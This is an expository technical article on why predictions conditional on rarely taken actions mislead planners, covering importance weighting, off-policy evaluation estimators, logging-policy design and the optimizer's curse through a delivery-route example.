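# Why predictions conditional on rarely chosen actions mislead AI planning and decision procedures

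## Predicting the result of an action that is seldom taken

An agent that chooses between actions needs a prediction of what would follow from each. A conditional prediction, written P(outcome | action), is a prediction of the outcome given that the agent takes a certain action. Robots, recommendation systems, language-model agents and formal theories of rational choice all depend on such predictions. They are usually least reliable for actions the agent almost never takes. Scarce data is the obvious reason, but there are several others, and collecting more data does not remove all of them.

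Suppose a delivery agent, a program that picks a van's route each morning, has a log of 10,000 trips. The van took the valley road on 9,990 of them, averaging 40 minutes, and the mountain road on the other 10, averaging 55. To choose the next route, the agent needs to predict the travel time on both roads. It has thousands of valley trips, covering every season and kind of weather, but only ten mountain trips. A model of the log can also be badly wrong about the mountain road and still look excellent overall, because an error of an hour on every mountain trip adds less than four seconds to the average error per trip.

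### How a planner works

A planner is the part of an agent that picks actions by looking ahead. It lists the available actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and takes the action with the best score. The delivery agent predicts 40 minutes for the valley road and 55 for the other road. It scores shorter trips higher, so it sends the van through the valley.

The 55-minute prediction for the mountain road matters even though the van does not take that road, because the agent can justify choosing the valley road's predicted 40 minutes only by comparing it with an alternative. If the mountain road would actually take 35 minutes on an ordinary day, the agent loses five minutes on every trip, entirely because its prediction for the road it rejected is wrong.

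The same holds for scores more complex than minutes. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who is 90% confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Weighting the value of each result by its probability gives studying a score of 0.1 and not studying a score of −0.6. She uses the −0.6 only to reject not studying, but without it she would have no reason to choose studying.

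Real planners reject far more action sequences than they accept. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) describes a small planner for Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. At each step, a learned policy proposes a sequence of 12 actions, and the planner adds random variations of it until it has 256 candidates. A learned model predicts where the agent and the block would go under each candidate. A formula then scores the predicted paths, mainly by the block's distance from the target. The planner executes the first action of the sequence with the best score, discards the rest and starts again.

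Predictions for seldom-taken actions can be much worse than a test on ordinary data suggests. Pandya compared a model trained only on recorded demonstrations with one also trained on the simulated results of altered actions. On unseen demonstrations, with the demonstrator's own actions as input, the two did about equally well, with normalized squared errors of 0.011 and 0.012. When Pandya gave both models random actions, the error in the predicted position of the block was 0.025 for the demonstration-only model and 0.007 for the other. Assuming that the agent did nothing would have given an error of 0.023, so the demonstration-only model was, on average, slightly worse than making no prediction of the action's effect. The test on the demonstrator's own actions did not reveal this.

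The part of such a system that makes predictions is a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) acknowledges that researchers do not agree on a definition of the term, but a functional one is enough here. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as one that predicts how the task-relevant parts of the environment may change, given the history so far and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions. It need not produce pictures, so a model that returns only a travel time for each road qualifies.

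### Policies, data and support

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The behavior policy is the one that produced the recorded data. Under the behavior policy in the delivery log, the van took the valley road with a frequency of 0.999 and the mountain road with a frequency of 0.001. The target policy is the one whose value someone wants to estimate, or that the agent will adopt. For example, a manager might ask how the van would do if it took each road half the time.

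Off-policy evaluation uses the old log to estimate how well the half-and-half policy would do, without sending out any vans. The half-and-half policy is 500 times as likely as the behavior policy to take the mountain road. This ratio is the action's importance weight, and the estimate multiplies the outcome of each of the ten recorded mountain trips by this weight.

Support is how well the recorded data cover the actions that a plan or policy would take. The minimum requirement, which statisticians call overlap, is that in every situation the behavior policy gives positive probability to every action the target policy might take. The delivery log barely meets that requirement. According to *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026), weak overlap makes estimates that rely on importance weights more variable and makes estimates that rely on a fitted model extrapolate further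 from the data.

Overlap fails when the target policy sometimes takes an action that the behavior policy never took in that situation. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) shows that no number of recorded trips can then identify the reward that follows the action. A million more valley trips would not help predict the reward for a third road that the van has never used. Any estimate for that road has to come from another source, such as a map, other vans, or an assumption that roads are alike.

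Bad predictions matter because of the choices they lead to, and regret measures the damage. Regret is the value lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best available one. In the example it is five minutes per trip. For a policy that acts in many situations and sometimes at random, the general form is

regret = average over situations of [value of the best action − average value of the actions the policy takes].

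Large prediction errors cause no regret if they don't change the ranking of the options. If the mountain road had taken 90 minutes instead of the predicted 55, the agent would still have been right to take the valley.

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, varied support and measured the effect on a planner's regret. They trained video-generating world models on pushing, kicking and robot-arm tasks in which the behavior policy departed from its default action in 25%, 5% or 0.5% of the recorded clips, then tested them on scenes that called for the uncommon actions. On a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average, the planner's regret with a standard model was 0.13 when departures made up 25% of clips, 0.26 at 5% and 0.69 at 0.5%. Departures are even rarer in the delivery log, at 0.1% of trips.

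### The ratio formula

Probability theory has a standard way to compute a conditional probability:

P(outcome | a) = P(outcome and a) / P(a), provided P(a) is not zero.

If 3 of the 10 mountain trips took more than an hour, then P(over an hour and mountain) is 3 in 10,000, or 0.0003, and P(mountain) is 0.001. Dividing gives 0.3, so we estimate from the log a 30% chance of a slow trip over the mountain.

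The smaller P(a) is, the more dividing by it magnifies an error in the numerator. If one more of the ten trips had been slow, the numerator would have risen by only 0.0001, but the answer would have jumped from 30% to 40%. One more slow trip through the valley would have moved the valley's figure by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The essay *Musings on Exploration* points out that this magnification affects estimators in general, including ones that don't count trips.

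When P(a) = 0, the probability that the action and the outcome occur together is also zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined. This is awkward for decision theory because, as Easwaran notes in *Conditional Probabilities*, it needs probabilities for the states of the world conditional on every possible act, including acts the agent is certain to refuse.

### Conditioning and intervening

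A conditional prediction is easily mistaken for an interventional prediction, usually written P(outcome | do(action)), which gives the outcome if someone set the action from outside. Easwaran illustrates the difference with vitamin D and sun tans. To condition on high vitamin D, a researcher finds people who already have high levels. Many of them will have a tan, because sunlight produces both. If the researcher instead intervenes by giving people vitamin D, they probably won't tan. The results differ even when both procedures are carried out perfectly.

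The delivery agent is exposed to the same gap, since drivers may have used the mountain road only when floods closed the valley.

Which of the two predictions an agent should use is a long-running dispute in philosophy. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should take the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should take the action with the best expected causal effects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two rules side by side, with u(e) for the utility of outcome e:

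- EDT picks the action a with the largest sum over outcomes of P(e | a) × u(e).
- CDT picks the action a with the largest sum over outcomes of P(e | do(a)) × u(e).

The rules differ only in whether the agent treats its own action as evidence about facts that the action does not influence. They give the same result when the action carries no such evidence.

Engineers mostly want the interventional prediction, because they want to know what the robot's movement will cause, but they mostly train models to make the conditional one. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume standard conditions under which the conditional distribution of outcomes, given the scene and the action, equals the interventional one. That is reasonable in their simulated tasks, where they control how the behavior policy picks actions. It is much less safe for a log of human decisions made for reasons that the log doesn't include.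 *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) observes that current foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for causal intervention. Querying such a model about an action therefore tends to return P(outcome | action), even when the user wanted the interventional prediction.

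### Three senses of "rare"

The P(a) in the ratio formula can be a frequency in a data set, an agent's forecast of its own behavior, or a model's probability that an event ever occurs. An action or event can be rare by any one of these measures without being rare by the others.

An action is rare in the training data when the behavior policy seldom took it. This problem affects robot planners with learned world models and any system that learns from logs of past decisions, such as a recommender that has shown some items to almost nobody. The actions missing from the log may be the ones that matter. The Shanghai team points out that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training set.

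An action can also be improbable according to the agent's own predictions. Ordinary planners don't predict their own actions; they take the list of actions as given and predict only what the environment will do. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict both, using a single probability distribution over everything that will happen, including their own actions. This distribution splits into a self-model, which gives the probability of the agent's next action, and an environment model, which gives the probability of what the agent will observe after that action. To plan, the agent uses the environment model to predict the result of every option, including those to which the self-model gives almost no probability. If the self-model gives an option zero probability, the environment model's prediction for that option is undefined.

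How likely an agent is to take an action is separate from how much data it has about that action. Suppose the delivery firm buys the records of a rival whose vans have crossed the mountain a million times. The agent now has plenty of data about the mountain road, but if it has settled on the valley, it may still put the chance of its own van taking the mountain road at one in a million. Conversely, a new agent with no data could be undecided between the roads, so that neither choice is improbable, even though its predictions about both are guesses.

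Finally, a condition can be improbable as a description of the world, whether or not it involves anyone's action. This concerns predictive models, which are trained only to predict data, such as a language model before further training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as a condition. The model predicts what would come next in a world where the user's text exists. A condition affects inferences about the past as well as the future. In the paper's example, learning that somebody will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow strongly implies that the treasure was there yesterday.

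Suppose a dispatcher gives a language model a delivery log that records a mountain crossing in twelve minutes, faster than any van has ever managed, and asks for the next entries. The continuation depends on what most probably produced such a log. A new tunnel could explain it, but so could a broken clock, or the log could be part of a short story. A user who wants a better result than anyone has yet achieved has to describe something that rarely occurs, so more ambitious requests tend to describe less likely conditions.

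A single system can meet all three. Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as an idealized version of today's foundation-model agents, which predict a running sequence of actions and observations. If such an agent had learned from the delivery log, its data would contain few mountain trips, and it would assign a low probability to taking the mountain road next. A prompt beginning with a mountain trip would also describe an unusual day, perhaps one with a flood in the valley.

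The predictions can then fail in a number of ways, and the remedy for one often does nothing for another:

- A handful of observations leaves a large error in the estimate, and dividing by a small probability magnifies it.
- A planner that searches for the highest score tends to find actions whose scores are too high.
- Whatever led someone to take an unusual action may also have affected how it turned out.
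- A predictive model continues from an unlikely event by way of its likeliest explanation, which may not be one the user would welcome.
- Forecasters have little reason to be accurate about an option that nobody is going to choose.
- An agent certain that it will not take an action has no conditional probability to consult.
- An agent that avoids an action because of a wrong prediction never collects the data that would correct it.

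## How a small action probability magnifies estimation error

The ratio formula multiplies any error in the joint probability by 1/P(a). Suppose the joint probability of a slow mountain trip, 0.0003 in the delivery log, is wrong by up to 0.0005 in either direction. Dividing by P(a) = 0.001 turns that into an error of up to 0.5, so the chance that a mountain trip is slow, estimated at 30%, could be anything from zero to 80%.

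Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, prove a general version of this for estimators with limited computing time. Roughly, they call an estimator optimal if no fast algorithm, even one given the estimate, can detect whether the estimate is too high or too low, apart from a small margin ε. To estimate a quantity f given that a condition L holds, they take an optimal estimator of the quantity that equals f when L holds and zero otherwise, and divide it by an optimal estimator of whether L holds. The result is an optimal estimator of f given L, but its margin is ε/P(L). This is the theorem behind the remark in *Musings on Exploration* that the magnification does not depend on counting trips.

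A companion theorem covers the reverse direction, from conditional to joint estimates. Multiplying an optimal estimate of whether L holds by a conditional estimate accurate only to within ε/P(L) gives a joint estimate accurate to within ε. If P(L) is 0.001, the error in the conditional estimate can therefore be as large as 1000ε while the joint estimate stays accurate to within ε.

Kosoy and Appel also derive a calibration result under an extra technical condition. If the estimate falls in some band, say 30% to 40%, in a share α of cases, then the true average for those cases lies within √(ε/α) of the band. With ε = 0.0001, this margin is 0.01 when the band contains every case, but about 0.32 when it contains one case in a thousand. All these results are upper bounds on the error, so an estimator can do better on a particular rare condition, for instance if mountain roads follow the same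 simple rule as valley roads.

### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation involves the same division. Write π(a) for the target policy's probability of taking action a, b(a) for the behavior policy's probability, and r(a) for the action's average outcome. The target policy's value is the sum over actions of π(a) × r(a). Multiplying and dividing each term by b(a) gives

value = sum over actions of b(a) × [π(a)/b(a)] × r(a).

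The right-hand side averages weight times outcome over trips chosen by the behavior policy, which are the trips in the log. The importance-weighted estimator therefore multiplies each recorded outcome by its importance weight, π(a)/b(a), and averages the products over all n trips. Statisticians also call it inverse propensity weighting or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If the behavior policy's probabilities are known and nothing outside the log influenced both the choice of road and the travel time, the estimator is unbiased, meaning its errors would average to zero over many logs of the same size.

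Any single log can still give an estimate that is far off. Suppose the target policy always takes action a, whose outcomes have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance follows in four steps:

- A trip contributes its outcome divided by b(a) if it took action a, and zero otherwise.
- The mean contribution is b(a) × μ/b(a), which is μ.
- The mean squared contribution is b(a) × (σ² + μ²)/b(a)², which is (σ² + μ²)/b(a).
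- Subtracting μ² gives the variance of one contribution, and averaging over n trips divides it by n.

So

variance = [(σ² + μ²)/b(a) − μ²] / n.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that trips on either road take 40 minutes on average, whatever the log's own averages, with a standard deviation of 10. For a policy that always takes the mountain road, with b(a) = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the variance is about 170 and the standard deviation about 13 minutes. Averaging the ten mountain trips gives a much more precise estimate, with a standard deviation of 10/√10, or about 3.2 minutes. The same calculation for the 9,990 valley trips gives 0.1 minutes.

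The valley estimate is more precise because there are 999 times as many valley trips, but the gap between 13 and 3.2 arises because the number of mountain trips in a log varies by chance. A weight of 1,000 is right for a log that contains exactly ten mountain trips. If 13 vans crossed the mountain and each took 40 minutes, the estimate would be 13 × 40 × 1,000 / 10,000, or 52 minutes. With 7 such trips, it would be 28 minutes. The count has a standard deviation of about 3.2 trips, and each extra trip adds 4 minutes to the estimate, so most of the error comes from variation in the count. Plain averaging removes this noise by dividing by the actual number of trips.

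*On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) splits the importance-weighted estimator's mean squared error into V1/n, which comes from variation in each action's outcomes, and V2/n, which comes from variation in which actions the log happens to contain. In the mountain example, V1/n is 10 square minutes and V2/n is about 160. The paper also shows that plain averaging is equivalent to importance weighting that uses the action's observed frequency instead of its true probability. Using this estimate, even when the true probability is known, therefore makes the answer more accurate, at least when there are few actions and each appears in the log.

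### Sequences of actions

The variance grows much faster when a policy takes several actions in a row. The weight of a trajectory (one recorded run of situations, actions and outcomes) is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose a route has 20 junctions, past drivers turned left or right at each with equal probability, and the target policy is one fixed sequence of turns. Although no single turn is rare, only one trajectory in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, contains all 20 turns, and its weight is 1,048,576.

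A log of 10,000 trajectories has a 99% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimated travel time is zero. If one trajectory matches and took 40 minutes, the estimate is 40 × 1,048,576 / 10,000 minutes, or about 70 hours. The estimator is still unbiased, because occasional estimates that are far too high balance the usual estimate of zero.

This can happen even when the target policy is similar to the behavior policy. If the target policy turns left 60% of the time and the behavior policy 50%, the average squared weight is only 1.04 at one junction, but it grows to 2.2 over 20 junctions and about 2,550 over 200. Subtracting one from the average squared weight gives the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026), in *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*, point out that the variance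 scales with this divergence, which can be infinite when actions are continuous, even for simple policies. For example, if both policies draw a steering angle from a bell curve, the divergence is infinite whenever the target's curve has more than twice the variance of the behavior policy's.

### What the standard corrections give up

Statisticians and computer scientists had worked out most of the usual corrections by the mid-2010s. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022; published in the August 2026 issue of *Statistical Science*) describes their properties. All of them reduce variance, but they introduce some bias or require an extra assumption or more from the data.

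The self-normalized estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the mountain road example, every mountain trip has the same weight, so the weights cancel and leave the plain average of those trips, with its error of 3.2 minutes. The estimate can no longer fall outside the range of the recorded outcomes, but it is slightly biased in small samples and undefined when no record matches the target policy. With 20 junctions and a single matching trajectory, it would give a believable 40 minutes instead of 70 hours, but it would be based on only one trip.

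Clipping, also called truncation, caps the weights. With a cap of 100, the standard deviation for the mountain road falls from 13 minutes to 1.3. But each trip now counts for a tenth of what it should, so the estimate averages 4 minutes instead of 40. This bias makes rarely chosen actions look worse than they are when the outcome is a reward, and better when it is something to minimize, such as travel time. The bias matters less if the heavily weighted actions contribute little to the target policy's value. Many learning algorithms clip weights at every update. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Behaviour Policy Optimization*, note that value estimates trained this way can settle between the values of the target and behavior policies.

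Per-decision weighting, which Precup, Sutton and Singh introduced in 2000, weights the time for each stretch of road using only the turns before it. A turn at the sixth junction can't affect how long the van took to reach the fifth. Out of 10,000 trajectories, about 5,000 match the first turn and about ten match the first ten turns, which is enough for a rough estimate of the early stretches. The final stretch still has a weight of 1,048,576. The method adds no bias, but the log has to record the outcome of each step. It also doesn't help when the only outcome that counts comes at the end, such as whether the parcel arrived intact.

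The direct method uses no weights. It fits a model that predicts the outcome of each action, then averages the predictions over the actions the target policy would take. A learned world model can serve as this model. Uehara and colleagues point out that the direct method can work with weaker coverage than importance weighting needs. If travel time depends only on a road's length and steepness, a log of other roads can be enough to predict the time over the mountain. If it also depends on something the model leaves out, the prediction is biased, and more data won't remove the bias.

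The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. Statisticians had studied it since at least the 1990s before Dudík and colleagues brought it to machine learning. It starts from the model's prediction and uses the log to correct it:

estimate = prediction for the target policy + average over trips of weight × (outcome − prediction for that trip).

The corrections average to zero if the model is right, and they cancel the model's bias if the weights are right. As the log grows, the estimate therefore converges on the true value if either is right, but it may not if both are wrong.

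How much the model helps depends on how good it is. Suppose an analyst has already fitted the model on other data, and it predicts m minutes for the mountain road. The variance formula stays the same except that μ − m, the model's error, replaces μ:

variance = [(σ² + (μ − m)²)/b(a) − (μ − m)²] / n.

Importance weighting is the case where m is zero, and it gives a standard deviation of 13 minutes. When the true average is 40 minutes, a model that predicts 50 lowers the standard deviation to 4.5. A model that predicts 100 raises it to 19, which is worse than having no model. Even a perfect model leaves a standard deviation of 3.2 minutes, because the mountain trips vary in duration.

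None of this removes the product of weights in a long sequence. Uehara and colleagues explain that if any part of the history may affect what happens later, the error inevitably grows exponentially with the number of steps, which is called the "curse of horizon". Estimators can avoid this growth if the current situation contains everything relevant to the future, which is known as the Markov property. In that case, a van that reached the twelfth junction by a different route is as informative about the road ahead as one that followed the target's turns. Estimators can then compare how often each policy reaches a given situation, instead of how likely each is to produce an entire history.

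Newer methods rely heavily on this kind of structure. In *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note that most existing guarantees need many trajectories, which may be impractical to collect. Their method models the long-run value of an action as a sum of curves, one for each of a few relevant features of the situation. They prove that the estimate becomes accurate as either the number of trajectories or their length grows, so a few very long trajectories can be enough. The error bound depends on the total number of features mainly through its logarithm. But these guarantees assume that the features' effects add together. A sum of separate curves for snow and steepness can't represent snow that slows a van only on steep roads.

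### Limits that apply to every estimator

Li and colleagues also worked out how well any estimator could possibly do. Suppose all anyone knows about the mountain road is that its average time lies between 0 and 120 minutes. A log without mountain trips looks the same whether the true average is 0 or 120, so any estimate from it misses by at least 60 minutes in one of the two cases. A log of 1,000 trips has a 37% chance of containing no mountain trips. Their lower bound on the worst-case mean squared error combines this problem with ordinary sampling noise:

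error ≥ ¼ × the larger of [R² × π(B)² × P(no action from B in the log)] and [V1/n].

Here R is the largest possible average outcome, and B is whichever set of actions makes the first term largest. For the mountain road and 1,000 trips, the first term is larger, so no method can guarantee a root-mean-square error below about 36 minutes. With 10,000 trips, the chance of having no mountain trips is about 1 in 22,000, so the second term is larger and the bound falls to 1.6 minutes. A better estimator could at best cut the plain average's squared error to about a quarter, and any further improvement would require more mountain trips or outside knowledge. For very large logs, the factor of a quarter disappears and the bound on squared error is V1/n, which plain averaging attains.

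When b(a) = 0, the log is certain to contain no such action, however long it is, and the floor stays at 60 minutes. Someone who guessed 60 without looking at any data would do equally well. Reweighting can't help, because there are no outcomes to multiply. The software may not report a problem, because a program that calculates weights only for recorded trips never divides by zero. If it evaluated a policy that splits its trips between the valley and a road no van has used, it would return about 20 minutes, because it counts every trip on the unused road as taking no time.

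Plain averaging has a similar weakness when there are many actions. Suppose a music service picks songs uniformly from a catalog of 10,000, has 100 records, and wants to estimate the value of the same uniform policy. Every importance weight is 1, so importance weighting takes the mean of the 100 outcomes, which is a sensible estimate. Plain averaging estimates each song separately and gives every song without a record a value of zero, so its overall estimate is about 1% of the true value. Li and colleagues show that with K actions, plain averaging can have a squared error about K times larger than the best achievable. They also prove that with no more than √K records, here 100, no estimator can reliably estimate the value of some target policies.

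Ma, Zhu, Jiao and colleagues (2021) show in *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* that, in this simple setting of single actions, an estimator that switches between plain averaging and importance weighting has the best possible rate of error at every sample size if the behavior policy's probabilities are known. If they are unknown, any estimator must do worse than one that uses the known probabilities, by a factor proportional to the number of actions the target policy might take. This is a good reason for a system to log each action's probability alongside the action.

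### Choosing which actions to record

An organization that controls its own data collection can choose b(a) to suit the evaluation. For a target policy that mixes several actions, the variance of the importance-weighted estimator is

[sum over actions of π(a)² × (σ(a)² + μ(a)²)/b(a) − value²] / n.

The variance of the estimate is smallest when b(a) is proportional to π(a) × √(σ(a)² + μ(a)²). So the best way to evaluate a policy is usually to run a different one that takes actions with large or variable outcomes more often, then correct with weights. Goodall and colleagues illustrate the idea with the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 4. Only about one draw in 32,000 does, so drawing from a wider bell curve and reweighting takes far fewer samples than sampling directly.

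Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply this to recommendations, where the outcome is whether a user streams the suggested item. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula simplifies to the target's probability times the square root of the chance of success. If a target policy shows two items equally often, and users stream the first 1% of the time and the second 25% of the time, the best logging policy shows the second item five times as often as the first. The resulting estimate has about 35% lower variance than one from running the target policy directly, and users stream 21% of the recommendations instead of 13%. Douglas and colleagues prove that such a policy gives a more accurate estimate and a higher reward than the target policy.

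They also simulated a catalog of 10,000 items and a target policy that recommends the ten best for each user. One logging policy chose uniformly from the whole catalog, and the other chose from the ten items with the highest noisy estimates. Uniform logging needed 100,000 observations to reach the accuracy that the other policy reached with 1,000. The reason is the same as in the mountain road example. Under uniform logging, each record has a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing one of the ten best items, and a record that does gets a weight of 1,000. With 1,000 records, each stream of such an item adds 1 to the estimate, so the estimated streaming rate can only be 0%, 100% or a higher multiple of 100%.

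That hundredfold saving depends on knowing roughly which items the target policy will recommend. If the noisy estimates leave out one of the ten, concentrating on promising items sets b(a) = 0 for that item, and the log contains no data about it. Douglas and colleagues call this the reward–coverage tradeoff. They show that uniform logging protects best against the worst case when neither the target policy nor the success rates are known. For a company considering several candidate policies, they derive a compromise that covers all of them.

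In 2024, Liu and Zhang showed how to use existing data to learn a good behavior policy for sequences of actions. Goodall and colleagues adapted the method to agents that are still learning. At each step, their behavior policy chooses an action with probability proportional to the target policy's probability times the square root of the expected squared future reward. They prove that its estimates vary no more than estimates from running the target policy, and vary less unless the expected squared future reward is the same for every action.

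They then added the method to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and trained simulated robots to walk, with ten runs per setting. On the four-legged Ant, the average score rose from 1,106 to 1,690, with standard errors of 111 and 125. On the one-legged Hopper, it rose from 2,126 to 2,770, but the standard errors were 492 and 296, so that difference could easily be chance. Both improved scores are the best of four clipping settings, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The experiments are evidence that the method can help agents learn, but they don't test the variance theorem directly, because its proof assumes no clipping and all the robot experiments clipped the weights.

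Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, found that a behavior policy tuned closely to one environment can be a fragile choice in another. This matters because engineers often develop the behavior policy in a simulator and then use it in the real world, where actions have somewhat different effects. They tested two earlier designs of this kind, from 2017 and 2022, on randomly generated decision problems and on a task of ordering stock for a shop. For each method, they searched for the change in the environment that would raise its variance the most. Variance rose more for both earlier designs than for simply running the target policy.

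The researchers' own method trains the behavior policy against an adversary that keeps changing the environment to make the variance as large as possible. This method's variance rose the least among the four tested. It was also lower than the variance from running the target policy in the same altered environment, but the researchers had picked that environment to be bad for the target policy, so the comparison favors their method.

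Defensive importance sampling, which statisticians had developed by 2000, is a simpler safeguard that mixes some data from the target policy into the collection. If the target policy supplies a tenth of the data, the combined probability of any action is at least a tenth of its probability under the target policy, so no weight can exceed 10. The same holds for whole trajectories of any length. The theory of learning with reused data commonly assumes that the variance of the weights is bounded, which is often false. Cesani and colleagues use defensive sampling to remove this assumption. They prove that halving the remaining shortfall in performance takes about four times as many trajectories, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Earlier guarantees for comparable methods that reweight old data implied about eight times as many.

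Defensive sampling is impossible with a fixed log, because it requires running the target policy. The delivery firm would have to send a tenth of its vans over the mountain. Over 10,000 trips, that would cut the error of the importance-weighted estimate from 13 minutes to about 1.2, and the error of the plain average from 3.2 minutes to 0.3. If the mountain road is 15 minutes slower, as the original log suggests, it would also add almost 250 hours of driving.

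## Why planners pick actions their world models overrate

A planner picks the action that looks best out of many, whereas off-policy evaluation starts from a target policy that someone has already chosen. The planner therefore tends to choose actions whose predictions are too favorable. Rarely taken actions are especially likely to be among them, because training does little to correct their predictions and noisy predictions are the most likely to rank highest by chance.

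### What training leaves uncorrected

Engineers usually train a world model to minimize its average error over the recorded situations and actions. With squared error, the loss is

loss = sum over situations and actions of [share of the data × average squared error].

An action that makes up 0.1% of the data therefore gets a weight of 0.001. If a model of the delivery log leaves out the choice of road and predicts a single travel time, the prediction that minimizes the loss is 40.015 minutes. This is almost exactly right for the valley but 15 minutes too low for the mountain. If trips on each road vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, this model has a loss of about 100.2, while a model that predicts the correct average for each road still has a loss of 100. Learning the difference between the roads therefore reduces the loss by only about 0.2, and a penalty on complexity can easily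 outweigh that gain.

A large neural network could fit all ten mountain trips as well as the valley ones. But if none of the ten took place in snow, it has to extrapolate to predict a snowy crossing, and its prediction depends on the network's design and on patterns in the rest of the data. It might add the valley's usual snow delay to the mountain's usual time, which would be far too optimistic if snow closes the pass.

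Drawing more samples from the model doesn't fix this. Many world models generate one possible outcome at a time, and a planner can average several to reduce the noise. But if a model's predictions for the mountain average 40 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, and the true figure is 55, the average of 10,000 samples will still be within a fraction of a minute of 40.

Models can also make errors on actions very close to the recorded ones. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, took recorded transitions (a situation, an action and its result), kept the situation and result fixed, and searched for a nearby action that lowered the model's prediction error. They found alternatives that the model predicted would end closer to the recorded result than the recorded action would. In the simulator, these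 alternatives ended up farther from it. A planner with that result as its goal would have preferred the worse action.

The researchers then added a training penalty for cases where such alternatives have a lower average error than the recorded actions. Planning success rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. They tested only one trained model per method, with five random seeds for the planner, so the smaller gains could be due to chance in training.

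### The optimizer's curse

Even if a model's prediction for each action is unbiased, the prediction for the action the planner selects is usually too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose the delivery log also covers 20 seldom-used roads, with ten trips on each. Each takes 40 minutes on average, like the valley road, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The average of ten trips has a standard error of 3.2 minutes, so about half of these roads look faster than the valley road. The agent picks the one that looks fastest.

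If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the largest of N errors averages

expected overestimate = σ × m(N),

where m(N) depends only on the number of options. For 20 options it is about 1.87, so the best-looking road appears to save 3.2 × 1.87, or about 5.9 minutes. The agent expects a trip of 34 minutes and gets one of 40.

Doubling the noise doubles the overestimate, but adding options has a weaker effect. Pandya's planner considers 256 candidates, which gives an m(N) of about 2.83, only 50% higher than with 20. Candidates that are variations of one another also share some of their errors, which reduces the effective number of options.

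Real differences between the options weaken the optimizer's curse, though less than first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose estimates each have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If each option is better than the next by one standard deviation, the excess is 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper reported an excess of 0.22 for that spacing because of a simulation error.

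Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01.

Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse concerns the estimate, and the choice may still be good. In the 20-road example, the agent loses no time by switching roads, because all the roads are equally fast. Suppose instead that each seldom-used road is really 3 minutes slower than the valley road. In about 98% of logs, at least one of them would still look faster, and the agent would lose 3 minutes on every trip.

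Unequal amounts of data make this worse. The estimate for the valley road is accurate to about 0.1 minutes, so random error can hardly make the road look faster. If all 21 roads are equally fast, the valley road looks best in only about one log in a million. A planner that takes the highest score will therefore tend to choose actions with little data. *Decision System Engineering* adds that when options have different biases, the planner also favors those whose bias raises their score. If extrapolation makes one road look 5 minutes too fast and another 5 minutes too slow, the planner is more likely to pick the first.

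### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution describing what the decision-maker expected before seeing the data. If both the prior and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

corrected saving = prior mean + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimated saving − prior mean),

where τ is the prior's standard deviation and σ is the standard error. Suppose the agent expects side roads to be as fast as the valley on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. Then τ² is 4, σ² is 10, and the fraction is 4/14, or 0.29. The apparent saving of 5.9 minutes shrinks to about 1.7.

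That is still an overestimate, because none of the roads saves any time but the prior allowed for differences between them. If the roads did differ, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the best-looking one would appear to save about 7.0 minutes. The formula would reduce this to 2.0, which is what the road would actually save on average.

In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in large-scale online experiments at Meta. In a 2026 version of the paper, they simulated 10,000 experiments and selected those whose estimated effect passed a standard significance test. The raw estimates for the selected experiments were too high on average, while the shrunken ones were unbiased, as theory predicts when the prior is correct. They warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably even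 more so after selection.

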